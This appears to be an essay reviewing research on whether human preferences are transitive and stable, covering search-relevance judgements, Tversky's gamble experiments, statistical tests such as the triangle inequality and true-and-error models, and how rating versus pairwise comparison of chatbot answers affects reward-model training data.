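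The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) illustrates the problem with a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. People can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, though they can tell the first from the last. The example comes partly from Luce's *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956), which pointed out that the usual theory of preference assumes people can tell any two values apart, and studied what happens when they can't.

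The same pattern accounts for 530 of the crowd's 668 failures with ties allowed. A triple with exactly two ties always breaks transitivity, so a triple with two or more ties can pass only if all three pairs are tied. The 32% in the table is the share of those triples in which all three were tied. The other 530 have exactly two ties, like pages A, B and C in the example. Each of these failures, taken alone, is consistent with every page having a single score and people missing small differences.

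The remaining 138 failures are harder to dismiss. In 127 of them, one pair was tied. For example, the crowd might prefer A to C and C to B, but call A and B equal. The other 11 were full cycles. All 138 make up 5% of triples, not much more than the 4% that formed cycles when workers could not choose a tie. By this count, allowing ties made the crowd look much less consistent than it was. Most of the failures would not stop a reward model from giving each page a single score.

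Forcing a choice also seems to bring out differences that people would otherwise leave unreported. If workers had tossed a coin whenever two pages seemed equal, about a quarter of the 778 triples with two or three ties (roughly 195) would have become cycles. Workers who had to choose produced only 97 cycles in the whole experiment. They were probably detecting differences even between pages that the other workers called equivalent.

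### Agreement and time

Hui and Berberich measured agreement between workers with Fleiss' kappa, which applies the same correction for chance to the share of judgements on which pairs of workers agree. It was 0.498 when workers had to choose, 0.253 when they could declare a tie and 0.170 when they graded pages. Given how often workers used each answer, these figures correspond to agreement on about 75%, 51% and 46% of judgements.

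Agreement was clearly higher for strict preferences than for weak preferences or grades, but the difference between weak preferences and grades was not statistically significant (p = 0.31). The large gain in agreement appeared only when workers had to pick one of the two pages, so seeing them side by side was not enough to produce it.

Much of the trouble with ties is deciding when to declare one. Hui and Berberich merged "A is better" and "B is better" into one answer, leaving only whether a worker had reported a difference. Kappa fell to 0.073, barely above chance. People have different thresholds for calling two pages equal, and pooling their answers mixes those thresholds. This also matters for chatbots, where two acceptable answers may often look tied.

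Weak preferences did better when Hui and Berberich compared the crowd's majority answers with grades from TREC's trained assessors. Kappa was 0.53 for strict preferences, 0.42 for weak ones and 0.28 for preferences worked out from the crowd's grades. Both kinds of direct comparison agreed with the assessors significantly more than grading did. The strict figure assumes workers would have matched the assessors on half of the pairs the assessors graded equal.

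The coarse scale may explain part of this difference, since workers had only three grades to spread over twelve pages. The extra opinions that help comparative judgement in exam marking can't explain it, because a direct preference between two pages rested on at least three votes, while a preference worked out from grades rested on at least three for each page.

Crowd workers took longer to compare two pages than to grade one, although they made the decision itself faster. Including reading, they averaged 34 seconds for a strict choice, 32 seconds when ties were allowed and 24 seconds for a grade. After reading, the decisions took 1.8, 2.1 and 2.6 seconds. The crowd workers had to read both pages in a pair, whereas Carterette and colleagues' judges usually knew one already. At the crowd's speeds, one person would need about 38 minutes to compare all 66 pairs for a query and 5 minutes to grade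 the twelve pages. Hui and Berberich paid $62.10 for all the strict preferences and $9.36 for the grades.

### Putting several good answers in order

People could reach 96% transitivity without any ability to order pages within a grade, because Hui and Berberich chose pages that ranged from highly relevant to irrelevant. A worker who could tell the three grades apart perfectly, but tossed a coin between pages of the same grade, could produce a cycle only among three pages of one grade. Just 12 of the 220 triples are like that. On average, a quarter of those 12 would be cycles, so 98.6% of the worker's triples would be transitive, compared with 96% for the real crowd.

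The test questions may have raised the figure further. Hui and Berberich based these questions on the TREC grades and removed workers who got more than 30% wrong, so the remaining workers were those most likely to share the assessors' order. Carterette and colleagues also favoured queries whose pages had previously received a mixture of grades.

Relevance to a query is also a narrower criterion than the quality of a chatbot's answer. Amidei warns that transitivity is a poor check on consistency when annotators are asked to judge something as general as "overall quality", because even a careful annotator can then produce cycles, as with the three medical answers.

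Annotators for reward models often have to choose between several decent answers, which is closer to ordering pages within a grade. Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker (2020), in *Assessing top-k preferences*, studied this kind of ordering using 173 questions with passages that TREC assessors had already graded. For one question, about foods high in iron, 55 passages had the top grade. The researchers themselves spent nearly 40 hours comparing the best-graded passages to find a winner for each question. Crowd workers, who could not declare ties, separately chose a top five.

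The researchers and the crowd picked the same best passage for 63 questions, or 36%. For 141 questions, or 82%, the researchers' choice was in the crowd's top five. Questions had about 15 candidates on average, so this is much better than chance, but the two groups were far from agreeing on the order. Some of the disagreement looks like a difference in taste, since the crowd seemed to prefer more direct answers and be less tolerant of long ones.

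The order also changes when the judges come from the same crowd. In *Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits*, Yan, Craswell and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers narrow down the passages for each of 50 questions to a final group, usually of nine or fewer, and compare every pair in it. The researchers then collected a second round of judgements on the same pairs. The two rounds shared a best answer for only 22 of the 50 questions, even though several passages could tie for best in each round. Yan and colleagues later found that 460 of the 1,570 passages had an exact copy among the candidates for the same question, so some of the differences between rounds may have been between copies of the same text.

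Despite these changes, the workers' preferences could still have been transitive, because preferences that are transitive on average can produce a different winner each time if each pair gets only one or two judgements. Yan and colleagues simulated 100 items in a perfect order, in which the better item won each comparison 75% of the time. The method they later used with the crowd, which eliminates weaker items in rounds, found the best item in only about half of 1,000 runs.

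## Repeated choices between gambles

One or two judgements per pair are too few to distinguish a real cycle in someone's preferences from a mistake. To test whether one person's preferences are transitive, researchers have to ask that person the same questions many times. Psychologists have mostly done this with small gambles, which look so alike that someone who has seen a few dozen can't easily recall what they chose last time, whereas most people would recognise an essay they had already read. Researchers have argued about the results for more than fifty years.

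### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) asked Harvard undergraduates to choose between five gambles, two at a time. From gamble a to gamble e, the prize falls and the chance of winning rises.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
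| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so a 25-cent difference in the prize was easy to see, while a difference of 1/24 in the chance of winning was hard to see. Tversky expected some students to ignore small differences in the chance of winning and choose the larger prize, but to choose the better chance when the difference was large.

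A student who follows this rule prefers d to e, c to d, b to c and a to b, because each step adds 25 cents to the prize and lowers the probability of winning by only 1/24. Over the four steps, the probability falls by 4/24. If that is too much to ignore, the student prefers e to a, which completes a cycle.

Small differences also caused most of the problems in the search-engine experiments, but people there called the pages equal. A single score per page could still explain their answers, whereas no such score for each gamble can explain Tversky's cycle. His gambles differ in two respects, so a student who ignores a small difference in one chooses based on the other.

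Tversky first gave 18 volunteers a short session and kept the eight who mostly chose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles but the better chance of winning when comparing a and e. Once a week for five weeks, these eight chose four times from each of the ten possible pairs, so each person made 20 choices per pair. Other gambles were mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember.

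Six of the eight students made choices that formed cycles. One chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. Tversky calculated that five of the eight violated transitivity by more than chance could explain. In an interview afterwards, another student described the rule almost exactly. Asked whether it could lead to intransitive choices, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their own preferences were transitive. People's belief that they judge by a consistent order is therefore poor evidence that they do.

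Tversky wanted to know whether he could reliably produce preference cycles, and under what conditions, rather than whether preferences are transitive in general. The spacing of the gambles mattered. Of 36 other students, 13 met the selection rule with the original gambles, 6 when he doubled the gaps in probability, and 8 when he shrank the gaps between prizes.

### Two tests and two advisers

Someone who chooses a over b 15 times out of 20 does not have one fixed preference, so researchers have to define transitivity in terms of how often people choose each option. Tversky used weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if someone chooses x over y at least half the time and y over z at least half the time, they also choose x over z at least half the time.

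Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that people can fail this test without ever having an intransitive preference. They prefer a test called the triangle inequality:

P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1

Here P(x,y) is the proportion of times the person chooses x over y, and the inequality must hold however the three options are labelled.

They explain the difference with a story about two students, Jim and Bob, who let their advisers choose whether to meet at the alumni centre (A), the business library (B) or the coffee shop (C). Each adviser has a different pattern of choices.

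| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jim's adviser | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | Fails | 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, passes |
| Bob's adviser | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Passes | 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, fails |

Jim's adviser picks whichever place is nearer to where she has just taught, which makes her seem irrational. From nearest to farthest, the order is A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays, and C, A, B on Fridays. Her order is transitive every day, and the cycle appears only when Jim combines her choices across days, just as a group's choices can form a cycle even when each judge's order is transitive.

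Bob's adviser cannot be choosing in this way. Suppose he also has a complete order each time. He ranks B above A on 10% of occasions and C above B on 10%. Whenever he ranks C above A, he must also rank B above A or C above B, so he can rank C above A on at most 20% of occasions, but he does so on 30%.

In what Regenwetter and colleagues call a mixture model, a person has a complete order of the options at every moment, the order may change from one moment to the next, and P(x,y) is the share of moments at which x stands above y. With up to five options, a set of percentages fits the mixture model exactly when it satisfies every triangle inequality.

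This defence keeps transitivity but gives up stability. Supporters of ranking claim that people's orders are both transitive and stable, but Jim's adviser has no stable order. Someone who decides every choice by tossing a coin also passes the triangle inequality, since 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is only 0.5. So passing the test shows only that the choices could have come from transitive orders, which may keep changing.

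The reason a person's choices form a cycle also matters less for reward modeling than for psychology. A reward model that gives each place one score cannot reproduce the choices of Jim's adviser unless it also takes the day as an input, even though she is transitive every day. Bob's adviser causes a milder problem. Scores can put his three places in the right order, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to his two 90% preferences would predict that he chooses A over C 99% of the time, when he does so only 70% of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity is therefore the more relevant test for a model with one score per item, although the triangle inequality is a better test of whether the person is ever intransitive.

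### How much of Tversky's result survived

Iverson and Falmagne showed in 1985 that Tversky had wrongly compared his results with a standard distribution that does not apply when the hypothesis is a set of inequalities. With the correct distribution, only one of the eight students significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky in the twenty years before 2011, but fewer than 25 of the correction.

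Regenwetter and colleagues then tested Tversky's data against the triangle inequality. Six of the eight students made choices that fell outside its limits, but only one did so significantly, and a second was on the borderline (p = 0.05). They also tested 107 datasets that pooled many people's choices. Twelve fell outside the limits, four of them significantly. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone could produce about five significant results in 107 tests. But pooling can hide the few people whose preferences do form cycles, and Regenwetter and colleagues put little weight on these datasets.

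Their own experiment avoided both pooling and selection. They recruited 18 students without screening them and gave each student three sets of five gambles. The first set used Tversky's gambles, with the prizes converted to 2007 dollars. The gambles in the second set all had the same average winnings, which makes the trade-off between prize and probability harder. The third set offered goods as prizes, such as 40 film rentals or about 15 sandwiches. Each student chose between every pair of gambles in a set 20 times.

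Only 2 of the 54 sets of choices significantly violated the triangle inequality, about as many as chance would produce. But both came from the same student, in the two sets with cash prizes, each with p below 0.01. If the tests were independent, the chance that any of 18 transitive students would fail both at that level is less than 1 in 500. So one student in 18 probably made choices that the mixture model cannot explain, and the other 17 showed no clear sign of doing so.

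The same paper gives a reason to distrust simple counts of cycles, such as the 99% and 96% from the search-engine studies. Suppose someone orders 102 items perfectly except for one reversed pair. The reversal creates one cycle if the two items are two places apart in the order, but 100 if they are the first and the last. In the experiment, the researchers assembled each student's choices into 20 rounds, which gave 200 triples per set of gambles. Random choices would turn about 50 of these into cycles. One set that passed the test contained 55 cycles, which is no better than random, while the two sets that failed contained 29 and 46.

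More recent statistical work has restored some support for Tversky. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) report in *Violations of transitive preference* that, under more accurate tests, three of the original eight students significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity. They also cite a Bayesian analysis by Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober, which compares how well rival hypotheses predict the data. It found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for six of the eight students, and against the triangle inequality for three. Across four later experiments with the same gambles, Bayesian analyses found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for just over 20% of participants.

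Even researchers who accept the cycles disagree about what causes them. Birnbaum (2010) found that few people's choices fitted any version of Tversky's threshold rule. Ranyard and colleagues found that a different rule did significantly better for about a fifth of participants. Under that rule, people weigh differences in prize against differences in probability without ignoring any.

That rule can also produce cycles if the weight given to a difference grows faster than its size. Suppose each 25-cent step in the prize counts for 3 points, while a gap of 1, 2, 3 or 4 steps in probability counts for 1, 4, 9 or 16. Then a beats b by 3 points to 1, and b beats c, c beats d and d beats e by the same margin. But e beats a by 16 points to 12, which completes a cycle even if the person carefully considers both prize and probability in every choice.

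### Allowing for mistakes

Under the mixture model, people can change their minds but never make mistakes. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, shows that this assumption can badly mislead researchers. Suppose someone always prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but picks the wrong gamble 10% of the time in each of those pairs and 30% of the time between X and Z. Their choice rates would be 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, the same as those of Bob's adviser. The adviser may therefore have had a stable order and made mistakes, most often between X and Z.

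The opposite mistake, taking cyclic preferences for transitive ones, is also possible. Suppose a person prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X a third of the time, has the reverse preference in every pair another third of the time, and ranks them X, Y, Z the rest of the time. They will choose X over Y, Y over Z and X over Z two thirds of the time each. These rates satisfy both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality, although the person's preferences are cyclic two thirds of the time.

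Both tests go wrong because they use only the percentage for each pair and ignore the combination of answers each person gives. Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model, first measures how often people make mistakes. The researcher asks each question twice in a short session and assumes that the person's true preference stays the same, so any change of answer must come from a mistake. If a person makes mistakes with probability e, their two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e).

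*Dominance and transitivity* (Birnbaum, 2023) gives an example in which 100 people choose twice between gambles A and B. In each round 75 people choose A, but 20 people switch between rounds. If e is the chance that a choice doesn't match the person's true preference, then 2e(1 − e) = 0.20, which makes e about 11%. Correcting for this error raises the share who truly prefer A from 75% to 82%. With three gambles there are three pairs to choose between, so there are eight possible sets of true preferences, two of which are cycles. The model estimates how common each set is. A cycle that a person repeats when asked again is much stronger evidence of a truly cyclic preference than one that appears once.

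Birnbaum applied the model to gambles from Pogrebna and Butler (2018), in *Predictably Intransitive Preferences*. Each gamble has three equally likely prizes, and one of their sets of three is:

- X pays £15, £15 or £3.
- Y pays £10 whatever happens.
- Z pays £27, £5 or £5.

X pays more than Y two times in three, and Y pays more than Z two times in three. If the gambles are played separately, Z pays more than X five times in nine. Someone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle: X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Pogrebna and Butler had 100 people make each choice twice for 11 sets of gambles like this one. They found cycles, but more ran in the opposite direction than in the one they had predicted.

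The true-and-error model has since given very different estimates of how common these cycles are.

| Data | People | Estimated share of true preferences that are cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Pogrebna and Butler, all 11 sets | 100 | 18% |
| Pogrebna and Butler, the four sets with the most cycles | 100 | 44% |
| Birnbaum, the same four sets, 60 answers per question | 22 | 14% |
| Birnbaum, the same four sets, 4 answers per question | 220 | 3% |

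The 44% is too high as a general estimate because picking the four most extreme sets favors those where chance added cycles. The 3% comes from the largest group of people and is the best guide to what a new participant would do in a short experiment. Before correction for mistakes, nearly 9% of the answers to sets of three choices formed cycles, so about two thirds of the apparent cycles were probably mistakes. The remaining 3% is statistically significant, but Birnbaum doubts that anyone should build a general theory of choice on such a small effect.

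The study of 22 students gives a better picture of individuals. Most students followed a transitive order more often than any other pattern, but Birnbaum found significant evidence that seven of them chose in cycles at least part of the time. One student picked the gamble more likely to win almost throughout the study. Another mostly preferred the safer gambles at first, but switched to cyclic choices late in the study and gave the cyclic answer to every question in the last eight of the 30 sessions. Averaged over all the sessions, this student's choices satisfy the triangle inequality for all four sets of gambles and weak stochastic transitivity for three of them, so both tests would have missed a cycle that is obvious from the answers.

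Several of these students showed cycles only after many sessions, which may be why the shorter study found so few. Annotators often work for hours at a time, so the longer study may be closer to their situation.

The 220-person study also suggests that people adapt to the questions they get. In nearly every choice, one gamble was safer and the other had higher average winnings. Birnbaum added a few choices with an obviously better answer, such as one between a certain $8 and a gamble that paid $10, $9 or $8. An estimated 45% of the 89 people who usually preferred certainty truly preferred the certain $8, even though the gamble could not pay less. About 3% of the other participants did. Birnbaum suspects that some participants had learned to look for the safe option without comparing the prizes.

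### Using response times to find real cycles

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses how long people take to decide to help tell real cycles from mistakes. Psychologists have known for over a century that people decide faster, and make fewer mistakes, when one option is clearly better. If an apparent cycle came from mistakes, at least one choice in it should have been close, and therefore slow. A cycle in which every choice was fast is therefore hard to explain as the result of mistakes.

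Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied this idea to data from two earlier experiments with gambles. In the first, by Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro, 60 people each chose 48 times between the gambles in each of 20 pairs. In the second, by Kalenscher and colleagues, 30 people in a brain scanner each chose 20 times between the gambles in each of ten pairs. As a rough check, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues called a pair fast if a person's average time on it was below that person's median. Of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity, 54% in the first experiment and 90% in the second involved only fast pairs.

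Their full method is much stricter. It counts a person as truly preferring x to y only if, for every time limit t,

P(x,y) × F(x,y)(t) ≥ P(y,x) × F(y,x)(t)

where F(x,y)(t) is the share of the person's choices of x over y that took no longer than t. In words, if we stopped the clock at any point and counted only the choices made by then, x would have at least as many wins as y.

Jim's adviser shows why the speed of the choices matters. Suppose she decides faster when one place is much nearer than the other. On Mondays and Fridays she picks A over B, but A is only one position ahead in her order. On Wednesdays B is two positions ahead, and she picks it quickly. She picks A more often overall but B more often among her fastest choices, so the response-time method does not show that she truly prefers A. The same happens with her other two pairs, so she has a cycle under weak stochastic transitivity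 but not under the response-time method.

More generally, mistakes can make someone choose the worse option most of the time only if they lean weakly towards it on many occasions and strongly the other way on a few. The strong leanings would produce fast choices, which would violate the condition. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that when the condition holds, the person's average leaning favours x for any shape of noise that averages to zero, as long as stronger leanings produce faster choices.

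Two people from the scanner experiment show the difference. One chose a $500 gamble over a $475 gamble 55% of the time, the $475 gamble over a $450 gamble 80% of the time, and the $450 gamble over the $500 gamble 60% of the time. This violates weak stochastic transitivity, but the last preference failed the timing condition, so Alós-Ferrer and colleagues treat the cycle as inconclusive. The other person's choices formed a different cycle, with preferences of 65%, 90% and 60%. All three met the timing condition, so the researchers count this cycle as real.

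The table gives the average results per person. A loop here is a sequence of three or more gambles in which each is compared with the next and the last with the first.

| | Davis-Stober and colleagues' data | Kalenscher and colleagues' data |
|---|---|---|
| Loops that violate weak stochastic transitivity | 20.8% | 15.4% |
| Share of those violations that the full method confirms | 19.2% | 39.6% |
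| Loops in which the method can determine every preference | 20.8% | 54.3% |
| Share of those loops that are real cycles | 19.2% | 13.8% |

The last row gives the main result. Among loops where the method could determine every preference, 19.24% were cycles in the first experiment and 13.83% in the second. The full method confirmed far fewer violations than the rough count of fast choices suggested. The rest of the apparent violations may be mistakes or real cycles that the method can't identify. Multiplying the averages suggests that confirmed cycles make up very roughly 4% of all loops in the first experiment and 7% in the second.

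Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call this conclusive evidence that intransitive preferences exist. Their proof rules out a very wide range of other explanations, including mixtures like that of Jim's adviser and the fixed order with uneven mistakes that could explain Bob's choices. But it assumes we know the true distribution of each person's choices and response times, and the experiments provide at most 48 choices per pair. The researchers check whether one estimated curve stays above the other, without allowing for sampling error.

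This is a real worry because cycle rates of 14% and 19% over loops of mixed length are not clearly lower than chance would produce. If coin tosses settled every preference, a loop of three gambles would be a cycle 25% of the time, a loop of four 12.5% and a loop of five about 6%. The evidence would be stronger if the same people produced the same cycles when tested again.

The experiments make it likely that some people sometimes have cyclic preferences between gambles. The clearest evidence comes from Birnbaum's students who gave the same cyclic answers session after session, because neither mistakes nor a changing order explains their answers well. The experiments give different estimates of how many such people there are.

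### From gambles to text

Similar cycles could easily arise with chatbot answers. In both of the experiments that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reanalysed, the most common cycles involved a series of small trade-offs that people accepted one at a time but reversed when they saw the total. Suppose a developer compares each version of a chatbot only with the one before, and annotators prefer each new version because it is slightly more pleasant to read and they barely notice that it is slightly less accurate. They might still prefer the first version to the tenth, but the developer would find this out only by comparing the two directly.

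Experiments on gambles cannot establish whether comparisons of chatbot answers would produce cycles more or less often. Tversky built his gambles to produce cycles, as did Pogrebna and Butler, and Tversky also selected the people most likely to show them. When he changed only the spacing of the gambles, the number of students who met his selection rule fell by more than a third. Pairs of chatbot answers that nobody has arranged this way may produce fewer cycles. They could also produce more, because answers differ in many respects, none of which is given as a number.

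Birnbaum's participants who took a guaranteed $8 suggest another risk for annotation. If the longer answer is usually the more thorough one, annotators may start to pick it without comparing the contents. Their preferences would then be perfectly transitive, since length puts all answers in a single order, but the reward model would learn to favor length. A high rate of transitivity therefore does not prove that annotators are judging quality.

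Response times would be harder to use with text, because people spend most of the time reading, as Hui and Berberich's crowd workers did. People also start to judge the text while they read, so timing only what comes after reading may miss part of the decision.

The true-and-error method would be easier to adapt. Annotators usually judge each pair once, so a developer can't tell mistakes from real cycles. The developer could ask each annotator to judge all three pairs from a set of three answers, mixed in with other work, and to judge them again later in the session, for a total of six judgements per set. The main danger is that annotators would remember their earlier choices and repeat them. Mistakes would then look rarer than they are, and the developer would count some of them as real cycles.

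## The same chatbot answers rated and ranked

To test whether the format matters for chatbot answers, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both ratings and preferences for the same answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. They used 500 pairs of answers, with both answers in a pair responding to the same instruction. Thirteen crowd workers rated the answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Thirteen other workers saw both answers in a pair and either picked the better one or called them equal. Bansal and colleagues call these choices "rankings", but each covers only two answers, so they are pairwise preferences.

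Four workers judged each item, and the researchers combined the judgements of three of them. The researchers turned the ratings into preferences, so that an answer rated 5 beat one rated 4, and two answers rated 5 tied. These preferences differed from the rankings for about 60% of the pairs.

### What the 60% contains

Rating and comparing led to opposite verdicts for only one pair in seven, though that figure could be misread as meaning that they usually do.

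| Result for the pair | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats favoured the same answer | 27.3% |
| Both formats gave a tie | 13.3% |
| The formats favoured opposite answers | 14.2% |
| Ratings tied, but the comparison had a winner | 27.5% |
| The comparison was a tie, but one answer had a higher rating | 17.5% |

The last two rows account for 45 of the roughly 59 percentage points of disagreement. Both formats produced a winner for 41.5% of pairs, and the winner was the same in about two thirds of those pairs, compared with the half expected by chance.

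The two formats also produce ties for different reasons. The comparison form asked workers to use the "equal" option sparingly. Ratings can tie because raters gave about 80% of answers a score above 4, which leaves only three scores for most of them, and because Bansal and colleagues rounded the average of three ratings to a whole number, so 4.67 and 5.33 would both become 5. If ties in one format were unrelated to ties in the other, both formats would give a tie for 12.6% of pairs (40.8% × 30.9%). The actual figure was 13.3%, so knowing that two answers' ratings tie barely helps predict whether people who compare them will find them equal. Even within a single format, Hui and Berberich's crowd workers barely agreed on when to call two web pages equivalent.

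People also disagree when they use the same format, so the 60% disagreement between formats is hard to interpret without knowing how often that happens. Bansal and colleagues compared the fourth worker's preference with the majority of the other three and found 62.7% agreement. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 40% agreement between formats, because it includes half a point whenever only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, the table above gives 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1% agreement between formats. The raters and the comparers therefore agreed with each other about as well as the comparers agreed among themselves. Neither figure is far above the roughly 55% that random answers with the same mix of ties would score.

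Format may still have some effect. The 63.1% is the agreement between two groups of three, while the 62.7% is the agreement between one person and a group of three. Combining opinions removes noise, so two groups of three who both made comparisons would probably have agreed more than 63% of the time. Bansal and colleagues did not test this. Nobody in their experiment judged the same answers in both formats, so the 60% does not measure how often individuals contradict themselves.

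A further test separated the effect of seeing two answers together from the effect of giving a score. Workers saw both answers and rated each on the same 1 to 7 scale that other workers had used to rate answers singly. The two sets of ratings implied different preferences for 58% of pairs. Bansal and colleagues think people attend to different qualities when they see two answers side by side, as in Hsee's experiments on joint and separate evaluation. But two batches of single ratings might have differed nearly as much.

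The formats tended to disagree on closer pairs, as one would expect from noise. The two answers' ratings differed by an average of 1.28 points when the formats favoured opposite answers, compared with 1.58 when they favoured the same one.

Some of the workers' explanations suggest that the format changed what they looked for. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people, using the word "peeling". One answer was a short question with no blank, and the other was a rambling story about an orange that gave away its own answer. The raters listed the rules that each answer broke and gave the short question a 4 and the story a 2. Two of the three comparers preferred the story, one of them because the short question was "kind of boring in comparison". But Bansal and colleagues' abstract describes the opposite pattern, with raters favouring dense answers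 and comparers favouring accurate ones. A few examples can't show which pattern is more common.

A language model can judge the same answers in both formats. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had thirteen models score answers one at a time and also compare them in pairs. GPT-5-Chat was the most consistent. Its scores and comparisons matched for 77.7% of the easy pairs, whose answers came from six models of very different ability, but for only 41.5% of the hard pairs, whose answers all came from one model. Much of this inconsistency has little to do with switching formats. When Feng and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, GPT-5-Chat's judgment changed for 14% of the easy pairs and 44% of the hard ones.

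### How often two annotators agree

Feng and colleagues also gave 50 of their questions to 20 graduate students. Different students saw the two orders of each pair, and they agreed on 85.5% of the easy pairs and 66.8% of the hard ones. They took an average of 7.3 minutes per easy comparison and 10.4 minutes per hard one. Hui and Berberich's crowd workers needed about half a minute to compare two web pages, so comparing long answers may not be as easy as comparing short or familiar items.

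Other studies of AI answers report agreement rates from barely better than chance to about 80%. *TaP* (2025), a paper on generating preference data automatically, reports close to 80% agreement between annotators who compared answers from two different models and could call a tie. Wu's 50 annotators, who had to pick a winner, agreed with the existing labels in a public dataset only 56.1% of the time. Agreement rates depend on how different the answers are as well as how well people judge them.

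Ties cause much of the disagreement here too. Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, asked six people to judge the same 120 pairs of answers, and dropped one who agreed less with the others. In 63% of the disagreements between any two of the remaining five, one person had called a tie and the other had picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well. Their average kappa was 0.68, which corresponds to 84% agreement if each answer won about half the time.

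The pattern was more extreme for research proposals. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), a paper on generating research ideas with language models, reports that two human judges gave the same verdict on only 44% of pairs but favoured opposite proposals on only 10%. On the remaining 46%, one judge called a tie and the other picked a winner. The paper describes its human judges as 90% non-contradictory, but this is a lenient measure, because a judge who calls every pair a tie never contradicts anyone.

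A developer who trains with the usual Bradley-Terry loss can drop the ties, since the loss needs a winner in each pair. That removes many of the disputed pairs, but it also removes the evidence that people found those answers equally good. The reward model still has to score those answers, and nothing in the remaining data directly trains it to score them equally.

### Asking the same person twice

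There is little evidence on whether a person's preferences between chatbot answers stay the same over time, because the most widely used preference datasets rarely include a second judgment of the same output by the same person (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*).

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on assistants that remember facts about their users, provides the most direct measurement. Participants compared two answers to each of several questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one that used personal information and one that did not. They could call one answer much better or slightly better, or call the two about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

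| First judgement | Same answer preferred three days later | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Both together | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The sample is small. Even if we treat the 75 judgements as independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 77%, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Also, for each participant, a language model chose the 15 of 100 pairs whose contents differed most because of the personal information, so people might be less consistent on ordinary pairs.

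However, the 68% figure may understate how consistent people are. Someone who first preferred one answer and later called the two about the same counts as having changed, although that is a smaller change than switching to the other answer. Participants in the full study called 18% of pairs about the same, so some of the 24 changes were probably of this kind.

If all 24 changes were reversals caused by mistakes, Birnbaum's formula for gambles gives an error rate of 20%. Two people who wanted the same thing from a chatbot but each made mistakes this often would agree only 68% of the time. The labelers for InstructGPT agreed 72.6% of the time. A good deal of the disagreement between annotators, which is often attributed to differences in taste, could therefore come from people who would sometimes change their own answers if asked again.

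Because consistency was low, the researchers trained and tested their reward model on only the "much better" judgements, which left 291 pairs. The model predicted 72.8% of them, close to the 73.9% that people repeated. If mistakes explain all the changes among strong preferences, a perfect model would be right about 85% of the time, so a model could in principle do better than people did.

These figures show that preferences are only moderately stable, but they don't show whether ratings are more or less stable. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) reports that, after one week, self-agreement was 0.73 among annotators who chose between two answers and 0.76 among those who used a five-point scale. Taken at face value, this counts slightly against the idea that choices are more stable than ratings. But each group had only five annotators, and Du gives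 few details of the scale or of how he measured self-agreement, so the result deserves little weight.

In PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, some annotators scored the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of these repeat scores, each by one annotator, and 20% of the pairs differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave a chatbot's standard reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

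That 20% can't be compared with the 32% of preferences that changed in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, because a person's score for an answer can move by 20 points without changing which of two answers scores higher, and a preference can reverse after a tiny change of opinion if the answers are close. Comparing would not have helped much with the greeting either, because an annotator choosing between two greetings would also be guessing. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that there is nothing in such a reply to have a preference about.

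The literature lacks a larger version of the three-day test in which the same people both rate and compare the same answers, and then do both again. Researchers could convert the ratings into preferences and, using the same rule for ties in both formats, see which format's preferences reverse more often.

### Reward models judged in both formats

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the format changes what a reward model learns. They had too few human judgements to train on, so they used GPT-3.5 to generate all the training labels, 24,600 ratings and 46,500 pairwise preferences. They showed GPT-3.5 each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its preference changed, which happened for about 47% of pairs. Removing the ties left roughly as many preferences as ratings.

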